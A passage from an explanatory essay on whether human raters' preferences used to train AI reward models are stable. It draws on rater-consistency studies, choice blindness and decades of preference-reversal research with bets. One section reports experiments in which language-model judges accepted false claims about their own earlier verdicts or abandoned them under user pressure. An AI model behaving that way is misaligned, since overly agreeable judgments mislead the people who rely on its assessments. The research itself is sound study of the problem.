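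The reactor pair is more worrying, because the average score differed by 15 points between the two prompts, and adding raters wouldn't remove that difference. One rater scored them 100 and 0, but the prompts may not be equivalent. One asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms" and the other how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second sounds more like it came from someone who wants electricity, so a rater could reasonably consider it less harmful. The Goldman Sachs prompts aren't rewordings of each other either, since one asks which degrees senior executives commonly hold and the other asks where the chief executive studied.

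With only three pairs, the 16.7% depends heavily on which prompts happened to be similar. A follow-up survey tested two pairs on 15 people, and two of them (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart.

In the other four pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to score higher. Raters scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as likely non-attitudes, though a single researcher decided which prompt was worse.

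People can be much more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, then saw some of the pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their scores changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the kind of similarity. But judging similarity doesn't require a preference, so this shows that people can repeat a judgment but doesn't show that they have stable preferences between answers.

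### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much inconsistency affects the verdicts in PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of equally large random groups of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The half of raters with lower ratios scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing raters with high ratios flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, or about 28 of the 150. The researchers conclude that inconsistency isn't neutral noise, because inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively.

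However, the ratio doesn't measure whether a rater would repeat a judgment. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts with different levels of harm, so a careful rater should give them different scores. Suppose two raters each score five prompts about self-harm and, for each rater, random groups of five scores have an average variance of 900. One rater gives the self-harm prompts scores of 80, 90, 90, 90 and 100, which have a variance of 40 and a ratio of 0.04. The other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which have a variance of 800 and a ratio of 0.89. By this measure, the second rater is much less consistent, but the reason may be that they are better at telling mild prompts from severe ones.

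The limited scale could also explain why steady raters seem harsher. Someone whose scores average 90 on a theme has less room to vary than someone who averages 60, because no score can exceed 100. The strong correlation (−0.65) between average harm scores and inconsistency ratios could therefore appear even if every rater would repeat every score exactly.

The 18.6% figure probably wouldn't hold for an ordinary dataset. Li and colleagues designed 64% of the prompts to have harm levels between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 1, where a small shift in the average can change the verdict. Removing the same number of raters at random would show how many verdicts flip only because the group is smaller. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model.

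### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with 50 raters, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of each rater's picks, the next page showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the rater to explain why. The raters failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%. One rater had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

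Raters who missed a swap may still have given stable labels. The swap came after they had chosen, and Wu didn't ask them to compare the same pairs again. A rater could prefer the same answer every time and still skim the next page, which showed only one of two unfamiliar texts. In 34.5% of swaps, the rater's explanation matched the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests they remembered something about it. Only 21% of explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Earlier research that Wu cites is stronger evidence that people construct preferences, because swapping people's choices between faces also changed their later choices.

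Wu's result shows that a plausible explanation is poor evidence of a real preference. The explanations for unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write.

Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. Each model compared two answers and gave reasons, and Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the models gave their first verdict without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim. In a separate test, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91% across the thirteen models with usable results.

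These tests provide little evidence about whether the models' first verdicts were stable. A model can catch a false claim by rereading the conversation, and it can give in to pressure because training has made it too agreeable. An AI judge used in training also usually gives its verdict without anyone arguing with it. Wu's models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current judges.

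### Testing for real preferences

The most direct test is to have raters repeat some comparisons. For a dataset of 10,000 labels, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest adding about 500 repeats. If raters agree with themselves 68% of the time, that would measure the rate to within about 4 percentage points, which is enough to assess the dataset. But with 50 raters, each would contribute only ten repeats, and the margin of error for each person would be nearly 30 points, too wide to identify bad raters reliably. More ambitious projects could repeat 20–30% of items after one or two weeks. Standard accuracy checks are a poor substitute, since Wu found that reversing 10% of training labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

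Developers can also reword questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" with "How dangerous is this prompt?" Even these questions differ slightly in meaning, because an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. Giving each version to different raters requires no extra labels, but it can't show whether the rewording would change any one person's answer.

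A "no preference" option lets people avoid inventing an opinion. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people compared a human's and an AI's edits of ableist language. They preferred the AI's edits 43.9% of the time and the human's 23.4%, and had no preference the other 32.7%. If the study had forced a choice and the "no preference" answers had split evenly, the AI's share would have been 60%, compared with 65% among the answers that did express a preference.

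Developers should distinguish "equally good" from "I can't judge". A rating of "equally good" is a judgment that a reward model can learn by giving the answers similar scores. Because "I can't judge" contains no information about which answer is better, treating it as a tie would wrongly pull the scores together. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option and not penalising raters who use it.

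Other changes encourage raters to think before judging. Wu suggests having them state their criteria before they choose, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having them rate qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately. When raters must also give an overall judgment, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest telling them how to weigh these qualities. Those instructions would probably make judgments more consistent, but partly because raters would be applying the developer's priorities instead of their own.

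### Filtering answers or replacing preferences

Once a developer has identified unreliable answers, the simplest remedies are to drop them or give them less weight. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where raters had called one answer "much better", because the slight preferences were too inconsistent.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a more drastic approach, in which researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed those that contradicted its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A chatbot trained on the revised dataset beat its starting model 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. On a summarisation dataset, the improvement was only 0.8 points. This method can correct mistakes, but it is as likely to reverse labels that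 reflect a rater's unusual and firmly held view as labels from a rater who clicked at random.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences should be the target of alignment. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For example, raters could check whether a medical assistant's answer tells users when to see a doctor, instead of saying which answer they like better. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also looks beyond preferences, because an AI system could satisfy them by influencing what people come to want.

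Agreed standards would help most where raters have no preference but can recognise a good answer. Raters would still need judgment to apply them. The PluriHarms raters, for example, differed widely in how they applied the standard "harmful". People negotiating a standard may also construct their opinions as they go, though they would have more time than raters to hear objections and revise them.

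### Who gets filtered out

Filtering out inconsistent raters could exclude the views of people who are unsure because a question is difficult. Suppose 100 raters judge whether a chatbot should refuse a request. Thirty firmly say yes, 20 firmly say no, and 50 are unsure but say no 70% of the time. On average, 55 of the 100 say no. If the developer removes the unsure raters, 60% of the rest say yes, so the majority answer changes.

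The unsure raters' answers lean towards no, so removing them may not make the verdict clearer, as it would if they answered at random. Some may be hesitant because they see good arguments on both sides. In PluriHarms, raters disagreed more about prompts with intermediate or high levels of harm, and Li and colleagues treat such disagreement as evidence that people have different values. Their personalised models also predicted individual raters' judgments better than general models did, which would be hard to explain if the differences between raters were only noise.

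Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that partly consistent answers may still be useful if they are given less weight instead of being discarded. But this would still give people with firm opinions more influence. A developer could compare the verdicts with and without the filter, then ask unsure raters for their reasons wherever the verdict changes. On a contested question, their reasons may support an answer that explains both sides.

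## Whether choosing, rating and pricing really rank options differently

If reversals come only from carelessness, they should run in both directions, with some people choosing bet A but pricing bet B higher, and others doing the reverse. If the way of asking matters, most reversals should run in one predictable direction. Psychologists and economists have tested this with bets for more than fifty years. There is much less evidence on the case closest to AI training, in which raters both score and compare the same answers.

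### Bets designed to produce reversals

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had noticed that people attend mostly to the chances of winning when they choose between bets or rate how attractive they are, but mostly to the amounts when they name a price. This meant they could try to produce reversals on purpose by pairing a safer bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, with a long shot that had about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average.

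They predicted that people would often choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Researchers now call this a standard reversal. In an opposite reversal, people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safer bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, reported three experiments. In the first, 173 students chose one bet from each of six pairs. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173, 127 set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one, and 144 never set a higher price on the safer bet after choosing the riskier one.

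The second experiment used 49 pairs of bets and asked 66 students for the most they would pay for each bet. People usually ask more as sellers than they offer as buyers, and this matters most for long shots. Selling prices for the long shots had averaged $3.56 above their average payoff, while buying prices were close to it. Standard reversals became less common, but 46 of the 66 students still made them at a higher rate than opposite reversals.

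In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They went through the choices and prices three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and only the final answers counted. The experimenter used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure, which rewards honest pricing. After a student names a selling price, the experimenter draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the student sells the bet for that amount; otherwise the student plays it. Students therefore risk missing good offers if they price a bet too high, and selling it for less than it is worth if they price it too low. Eleven of the 14 students still made standard reversals.

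| Experiment | Chose the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: selling prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 12% | 43% | 3% |
| 2: buying prices, imaginary bets | 53% | 39% | 27% | 13% |
| 3: selling prices, real bets | 57% | 30% | 32% | 5% |

The experimenter then interviewed the 11 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after the experimenter showed them that a trader could use their answers as a money pump. Two refused to change anything. One student explained that the long shot had seemed different when priced alone because "it wasn't being compared with something".

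The effect extends beyond students. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found it among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

### How far careless answers can go

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether errors alone could produce these results. Suppose each person truly prefers one bet in a pair, and the safer bet is the true favourite in a share p of cases. A choice misreports the preference with probability r, and a pair of prices misreports it with probability s. Then

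standard reversals = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

opposite reversals = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

Subtracting one from the other gives

standard − opposite = (2p − 1)(s − r)

Errors can therefore produce a lopsided pattern if most people favour the safer bet and prices are more error-prone than choices. For example, if 80% truly prefer the safer bet, 5% of choices are wrong and 30% of prices are wrong, standard reversals occur 23.5% of the time and opposite ones 8.5%. A lopsided count therefore does not by itself prove that the way of asking matters.

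However, as long as r and s are both below one half, errors can't make choices and prices favour different bets overall. The bet that most people truly prefer will still get most of the choices and most of the higher prices. But in all three experiments, the safer bet got most of the choices and the long shot got most of the higher prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the error model for each experiment.

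In the first experiment this conflict is weaker than it looks, because the choices split almost evenly. Suppose 90% of people truly prefer the long shot, and prices are wrong 2% of the time but choices 49% of the time. This would give 43% standard reversals and 6% opposite ones, close to the 43% and 3% in the data. But the strength of preference people reported counts against this explanation. They rated each choice on a four-point scale from "slight" to "very strong", and 65% of them never used "slight". Their average rating for choosing the safer bet was 3.10 when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they didn't. Choice-blindness experiments show that people can be confident about choices they barely made, so a better test needs choices that clearly favour one bet.

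### Economists try to remove the effect

Reversals challenged economic theory, which assumes that one set of preferences determines both choices and prices. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) set out to show that the psychologists' results had no bearing on economics. They suspected that students with nothing at stake had little reason to think carefully, so they paid people according to one randomly selected decision. They also tightened the controls and tested other explanations, such as people taking more risks once they felt richer. Reversals persisted at about the same overall rate.

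That left at least two possibilities. People might value bets differently when they price them than when they choose between them, which would violate procedure invariance. Or their prices might match their choices, but the choices themselves might be intransitive. Suppose someone prefers the long shot to $8 in cash, $8 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. They will price the long shot above $8 and the safer bet below it, then choose the safer bet. Their choices are inconsistent even without the prices, so this reversal doesn't show that pricing and choosing rank the bets differently.

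### What an added cash option reveals

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's 1990 experiments separated these explanations by adding a sure amount of cash. The procedure had four steps:

1. People chose between the two bets in each pair and also priced each bet.
2. They chose between each bet and a cash amount that the researchers had set in advance.
3. The researchers picked out the standard reversals in which the cash amount fell between the two prices. In these cases, the prices imply that the person would take the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safer bet.
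4. They checked whether the person's choices against the cash agreed.

Standard reversals made up 45% of responses, and opposite reversals 4%. The table shows the four possible patterns among the standard reversals that the researchers could diagnose.

| Long shot or cash? | Safer bet or cash? | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | The prices match the choices, but the choices form a cycle | 10% |
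| Cash | Cash | The price of the long shot is too high | 66% |
| Long shot | Safer bet | The price of the safer bet is too low | 6% |
| Cash | Safer bet | Both prices are wrong | 18% |

Only the first pattern, which makes up 10% of the reversals, can be put down to intransitivity. The other 90% are failures of procedure invariance, mostly because people overprice the long shot.

"Too high" here means higher than the person's own choices imply. Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, point out that choices need not be the true standard. They also question how the 1990 experiments paid people. Critics had argued that the BDM procedure could cause reversals in people who break one of the usual axioms about risk, so these experiments used the prices only to rank the bets. Half the time people played the bet they had chosen, and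 half the time the bet they had priced higher. This answered the critics, but people gained nothing by getting the exact amounts right.

The 10% figure is uncertain too. A cash amount chosen in advance will miss some people's cycles, because their choices may be intransitive only over a narrow range of amounts. It can also produce false cycles. Loomes and Pogrebna describe people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next but contain no underlying cycle. With a badly chosen cash amount, about 12.6% of them would show a cycle in the standard direction and 2.6% in the opposite direction.

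### Why the question changes the weights

The leading explanation for the high prices is *scale compatibility*, which means that people give more weight to information expressed in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of losing, but not far enough. A safer bet needs only a small adjustment, so its price comes out about right, but a long shot needs a large one and ends up overpriced. One student defended his price for a bet with a 7-in-36 chance of winning by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out the odds, the student admitted he hadn't been thinking about them.

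Their second experiment used bets varied enough to show what affected each kind of answer, and the results support this explanation. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safer bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes had almost no relation to their choices (−0.03). Choices depended on the possible losses instead. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger loss, compared with 34% when the safer bet did. The losses made no difference to which bet people priced higher.

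Another explanation, *prominence*, is that people who have to pick one option tend to favour whichever is better on the most important attribute, perhaps because that is easy to justify. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) described two road-safety programmes. One would reduce casualties to 500 a year for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of people chose the programme with fewer casualties. Other people saw the programmes with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally good. Nearly all of their answers implied a preference for the cheaper programme.

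Both effects fit a model called *contingent weighting*, in which people use the same attributes for every task but weight them differently. For a bet with a chance P of winning a prize X, a simple version is

value = log P + a log X

where a is the weight on the prize and depends on the task. When a is 1, the formula ranks bets by their average payoff. For the bets of 28/36 for $10 and 3/36 for $100, using logarithms to base 10,

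value of safer bet − value of long shot = log(28/3) − a log(100/10) = 0.97 − a

The order of the two bets changes when the weight a is 0.97. If someone uses a weight of 0.9 when choosing and 1.1 when pricing, they will choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher. Neither answer has to be a mistake, and they would give both again if asked.

The formula also implies that reversals should be rare when one option is clearly better. If the long shot's prize falls to $50, the order changes at a = 1.39, so a shift from 0.9 to 1.1 no longer changes it, and people both choose the safer bet and price it higher. Random error would produce the same pattern, since close pairs are easiest to misjudge. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to look at the direction of reversals among close pairs as well as their frequency.

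### The case for error

Some economists still think stable preferences and random error are enough to explain reversals, at least when people have good reason to be accurate. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments according to how each paid people. They agree that error can't explain the original results. But where the payments rewarded truthful answers, choices and prices came closer together, and a model of stable preferences with errors fitted the data as well as any model could. On this reading, Grether and Plott's overall reversal rate hid a real change in behaviour.

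Two related studies point to the same conclusion. *Preference Reversals and Induced Risk Preferences* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2003) used lottery-based payments to make people more or less willing to take risks. People still reversed their preferences, but not in the usual pattern that scale compatibility predicts. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2012) compared imaginary gambles with ones people played for nothing and ones they played for money, and reported that playing a gamble out has its own effect.

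This debate matters for AI training because raters are more like the students who made imaginary bets. They are paid for their labels, and they usually don't bear the consequences of the answer they prefer. Even if good incentives eliminated reversals in the laboratory, ordinary rating work doesn't provide those incentives.

Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, attribute reversals partly to error. They had 60 people price bets in the usual way, then changed the units of the answer from money to probability. In the new task, a person receives some cash and names the lowest chance of winning a prize that they would accept in exchange for it. Suppose someone would give up $4 for no less than a 50% chance of $12, and $6 for no less than a 20% chance of $40. The second bet is worth more to them, so they should choose it over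 the first.

Standard reversals fell from 45% with prices to 17% with probabilities. This overstates the change a little, because one of the five pairs in the probability task could produce only opposite reversals. In the other four, the rate fell from 43% to 21%. In the fifth, people made opposite reversals 52% of the time.

Collins and James then fitted a model in which the chance of misreporting a preference depends on the bets' odds and prizes. For the probability task, it predicted 23% standard and 10% opposite reversals, and the observed rates were 17% and 10%. For the pricing task, it predicted about 20% of each, but the observed rates were 45% and 3%. Random error can therefore roughly account for the reversals in the probability task, but it can't explain why people favour the long shot so strongly when they set prices.

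The probability task produced fewer reversals, but the answers themselves were less sensible. People more often valued a bet above another that had the same prize and better odds.

### Repeating every question

If reversals come from noise, repeating the questions should average the noise out. Loomes and Pogrebna tested this by asking the same people the same questions many times. They used only choices to infer what each bet was worth to a person. In their first experiment, people chose between a bet and nine sure amounts from £4 to £12, four times each. They estimated the bet's value as £3.50 plus 25p for each time the person chose it, so the estimate for someone who chose the bet in 16 of the 36 questions was £7.50.

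Their second experiment also asked people to state the value directly, using the BDM procedure. The researchers made this task as similar to a choice as they could. People moved a slider to the point where they would switch from preferring the bet to preferring the money, and the instructions didn't mention prices, buying or selling. The 184 participants valued each bet four times and chose eight times between the safer bet, an 80% chance of £12, and the long shot, a 25% chance of £50. The researchers took the median of each participant's four valuations of a bet.

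| How people valued the bets | Average value of safer bet | Average value of long shot | People with standard reversals | People with opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from repeated choices | £8.18 | £6.55 | 12 | 1 |
| Stated directly | £8.87 | £18.32 | 117 | 1 |

When people only made choices, the few reversals that remained were small. When the same people stated values, nearly two thirds made a standard reversal. Eighty-five people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, yet chose the safer bet all eight times.

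These results also fill the gap left by the first experiment in 1971. People chose the safer bet 80% of the time, which is far from an even split, but 85% of them put a higher value on the long shot. A single set of preferences cannot produce both figures with error rates below one half.

The stated values were also consistent. Participants who put a high value on one long shot nearly always put a high value on a second one (a rank correlation of 0.92). But the value someone stated for a long shot was only weakly correlated with the value inferred from their choices about the same bet (0.17). People seem to use different methods for choosing and pricing, each fairly reliable.

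A defender of the error view could reply that the incentives were weak. Each participant's payment depended on one question chosen at random from many, and Loomes and Pogrebna concede that long sessions dilute the reward for each answer. Weak incentives might explain careless answers, but not why people erred so consistently in one direction.

Error therefore explains some reversals, and probably most of the few that occur when people only make choices. Better incentives may reduce the rest. But pricing long shots and safe bets in money ranks them differently from choosing between them, and the difference is too large and regular to be noise.

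### Ratings are not prices

AI developers don't ask raters how much they would pay for an answer, so the result for prices may not carry over. The 1990 experiments, which included delayed payments such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, give some reason to doubt that it does. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced the later one higher 75% of the time, and more than half of responses were reversals. When people rated how attractive the payments were, their ratings and choices conflicted only 11% of the time. Scale compatibility predicts this, because an attractiveness rating isn't in dollars and so doesn't draw attention to the larger sum.

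A rating can also differ from a comparison because of how many options each person sees. In a comparison, a person sees both options, which psychologists call *joint evaluation*. In *separate evaluation*, each person sees only one. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the larger one ($27 against $19). Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the smaller one would pay more ($24 against $20).

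Everyone in Hsee's experiment answered in dollars, so the units can't explain the reversal. Hsee argues that it happens because some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. A second dictionary gives people something to compare the number of entries with. The delayed payments were easier to judge alone, since most people have some idea what $1,600 is worth and how long five years is. This may be why ratings and choices agreed so well for them.

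The same thing could happen with chatbot answers. Suppose a user asks about a drug's side effects. Answer A lists four of them in clear prose, while answer B lists seven but is clumsily written. A rater who sees only A can't easily tell that it leaves out three, but a rater who sees only B can see straight away that it is clumsy. Separate ratings would then favour A, and a direct comparison would favour B.

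Seeing both answers doesn't always lead to a better judgment. A difference that nobody would notice in normal use, such as one extra bullet point, may decide a comparison because it is the easiest to see. Users tend to read one answer at a time, so separate ratings may be closer to their experience. In the drug example, though, the comparison is more useful, because the missing side effects matter to users whether or not they notice the omission.

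A dataset of "ratings" may involve joint or separate evaluation. When PRISM's raters scored up to four answers on one screen, they were evaluating them jointly, so Hsee's result gives no reason to expect those scores to conflict with comparisons.

### Ratings and comparisons of AI answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate and compare the same chatbot answers, which came from Alpaca-7B, a small model that is now long out of date. In one task, people scored each answer from 1 to 7. In the other, they picked the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers converted the scores into rankings, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4, and compared these rankings with the direct choices for 500 pairs.

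The paper's headline result is that ratings and comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time. Most of this disagreement involved ties.

| Ratings against comparisons | Human raters | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, including ties | 41% | 42% |
| Tied ratings, but one answer won the comparison | 28% | 30% |
| Different ratings, but a tied comparison | 18% | 19% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

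Only the last row contains preference reversals. Ties are common on a seven-point scale, especially when about 80% of the scores are above 4, and a comparison can easily reveal a difference too small to change a score. Even so, the two methods were only loosely related. When human raters expressed a preference both times, they favoured opposite answers about a third of the time. Across all pairs, 14% had opposite winners, compared with the 20% expected if ratings and comparisons were unrelated.

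Raters who disagree with one another could produce the same result. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparisons matched the majority verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45%). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one involves a majority verdict, but they suggest that changing the task caused little more disagreement than changing the rater.

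Random error could also explain why the answers in conflicting pairs were closer in quality than those in consistent pairs, and why comparisons of the conflicting pairs varied more from person to person. Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters attend to different qualities in each task, but their evidence is a handful of explanations, some of which conflict. The abstract describes raters who score dense answers higher but favour accuracy in comparisons. In an example in the main text, raters prefer an answer for its density when comparing, but mark it down for its density when scoring. With bets, researchers could predict which option would be favoured by pricing, but nobody has shown that the difference between rating and comparing answers is similarly predictable.

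A second experiment gives somewhat better evidence of a systematic difference. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human judges then evaluated these selections, and a randomly chosen Alpaca answer, against the answers of an older OpenAI model.

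| How people judged the answers | Gain over a random answer, model trained on ratings | Gain over a random answer, model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating them | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The model trained on comparisons did much better than the one trained on ratings when people compared answers, but not when they rated them. If the two tasks differed only in noise, the same model should win under both, though the noisier task might shrink its lead. But the ratings model's advantage in the bottom row is tiny, and with 553 prompts each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points. The result is a reason to check a chatbot with more than one kind of judgment, but it isn't strong evidence that people rank answers differently in the two tasks.

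NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) offers a larger set of paired judgments. After raters had scored the answers in HelpSteer2 for helpfulness and other qualities, NVIDIA had raters compare roughly 7,000 pairs of those answers and explain their choices in writing. It trained its best reward model on the ratings first and then on the comparisons, so the two kinds of judgment must have a good deal in common. But a reward model can benefit from both even if they conflict on many individual pairs, and its accuracy doesn't show whether those conflicts are errors.

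To find out, a developer would need the same raters to do both tasks and to repeat each one. Suppose they agree with themselves on 68% of repeated comparisons, as in the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If ratings were equally noisy and reflected the same preferences, the two tasks would also agree on 68% of pairs. If the true preferences differed between tasks on a share d of pairs, agreement would fall to

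0.68(1 − d) + 0.32d = 0.68 − 0.36d

If d is 14%, that is 63%. A gap of 5 points would be clear in a test with 2,000 pairs for each figure, but it could easily be chance with 500. So even the largest plausible effect in Bansal and colleagues' data would be hard to detect with 500 pairs for each figure.

A more efficient test would predict the direction of the reversal, as the experiments with bets did. A developer could take a good answer, remove one important fact, and polish the writing. If Hsee's explanation applies to chatbots, separate ratings should favour the polished version more often than side-by-side comparisons do. Random error could also produce that difference if one task is noisier than the other. A full reversal, where most ratings favour the polished version and most comparisons favour the original, would be stronger evidence. Random error can't cause that as long as raters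 are right more often than wrong in both tasks.

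## Whether individuals have cyclic preferences

Groups can have cyclic preferences even when none of their members do. If individual raters had them too, the case for models that represent cycles would be stronger, because a cycle would then describe what somebody wants and not just how a group divides. In the betting experiments with an added cash option, cyclic choices explained only 10% of the reversals, but the researchers hadn't chosen those bets to produce cycles. Two decades earlier, Amos Tversky had tried to choose bets that would.

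### Tversky's five lotteries

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky had people choose between pairs of lotteries that paid either a prize or nothing.

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step down the table adds about four percentage points to the chance of winning and takes 25 cents off the prize. Tversky expected some people to ignore such a small difference in chance when comparing neighbouring lotteries, and pick the larger prize. He expected the same people to notice the larger difference in chance between a and e, and pick e.

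In a pretest, 18 students chose three times between each neighbouring pair of lotteries and between a and e. Eight of them showed the expected pattern and came back for the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions they chose 20 times between each of the ten possible pairs, with other choices mixed in, and after each session they played one of their chosen lotteries for real. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reproduces some of the results. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

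Tversky judged that five of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in his statistical test and could confirm only one of the five. Ranyard and colleagues confirmed three using a more accurate test. Tversky had picked these eight because they seemed prone to cycles, so the results are weak evidence of how common cycles are.

### How a sensible rule can produce a cycle

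Tversky's explanation was a rule called a *lexicographic semiorder*. A person first compares the options on the most important quality. If the difference is large enough, they choose the option that is better on it. If the difference is small, they ignore it and choose based on another quality.

Suppose a rater scores three chatbot answers out of ten for accuracy and for clarity. When comparing two of them, the rater picks the more accurate answer if their accuracy scores differ by at least two points, and the clearer answer otherwise.

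| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 5 |

A and B are only one point apart on accuracy, so the rater picks A, which is clearer. The rater picks B over C for the same reason. But C is two points more accurate than A, so the rater picks C over A. The rater could easily defend each choice and would make it again.

People probably don't follow the rule this strictly. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes a test with two bets. One pays $4.25 if it wins and $3.25 if it loses, and the other pays $7.25 or $1.25. The chance of winning varies but is always the same for both bets, so under a semiorder it shouldn't affect the choice. But 95% of people preferred the first bet when the chance of winning was 5%, and only 7% did when it was 95%.

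### A person who changes rankings can look cyclic

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that Tversky's test can find a cycle where none exists. In their example, a student meets an adviser three times a week and always offers a choice of two places. The adviser picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

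This looks like a cycle, but the adviser always picks the nearer place, and teaches in a different building each day.

| Day | Nearest | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

The adviser's ranking is transitive on each day, so a reward model that took the day as an input could represent these preferences with ordinary scores, without cycles.

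Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test, the *triangle inequality*:

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

where P(xy) is the chance of choosing x over y. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. However often a person switches rankings, the win rates for x over y, y over z and z over x therefore can't add up to more than 200%. Replacing P(zx) with 1 − P(xz) gives the formula above.

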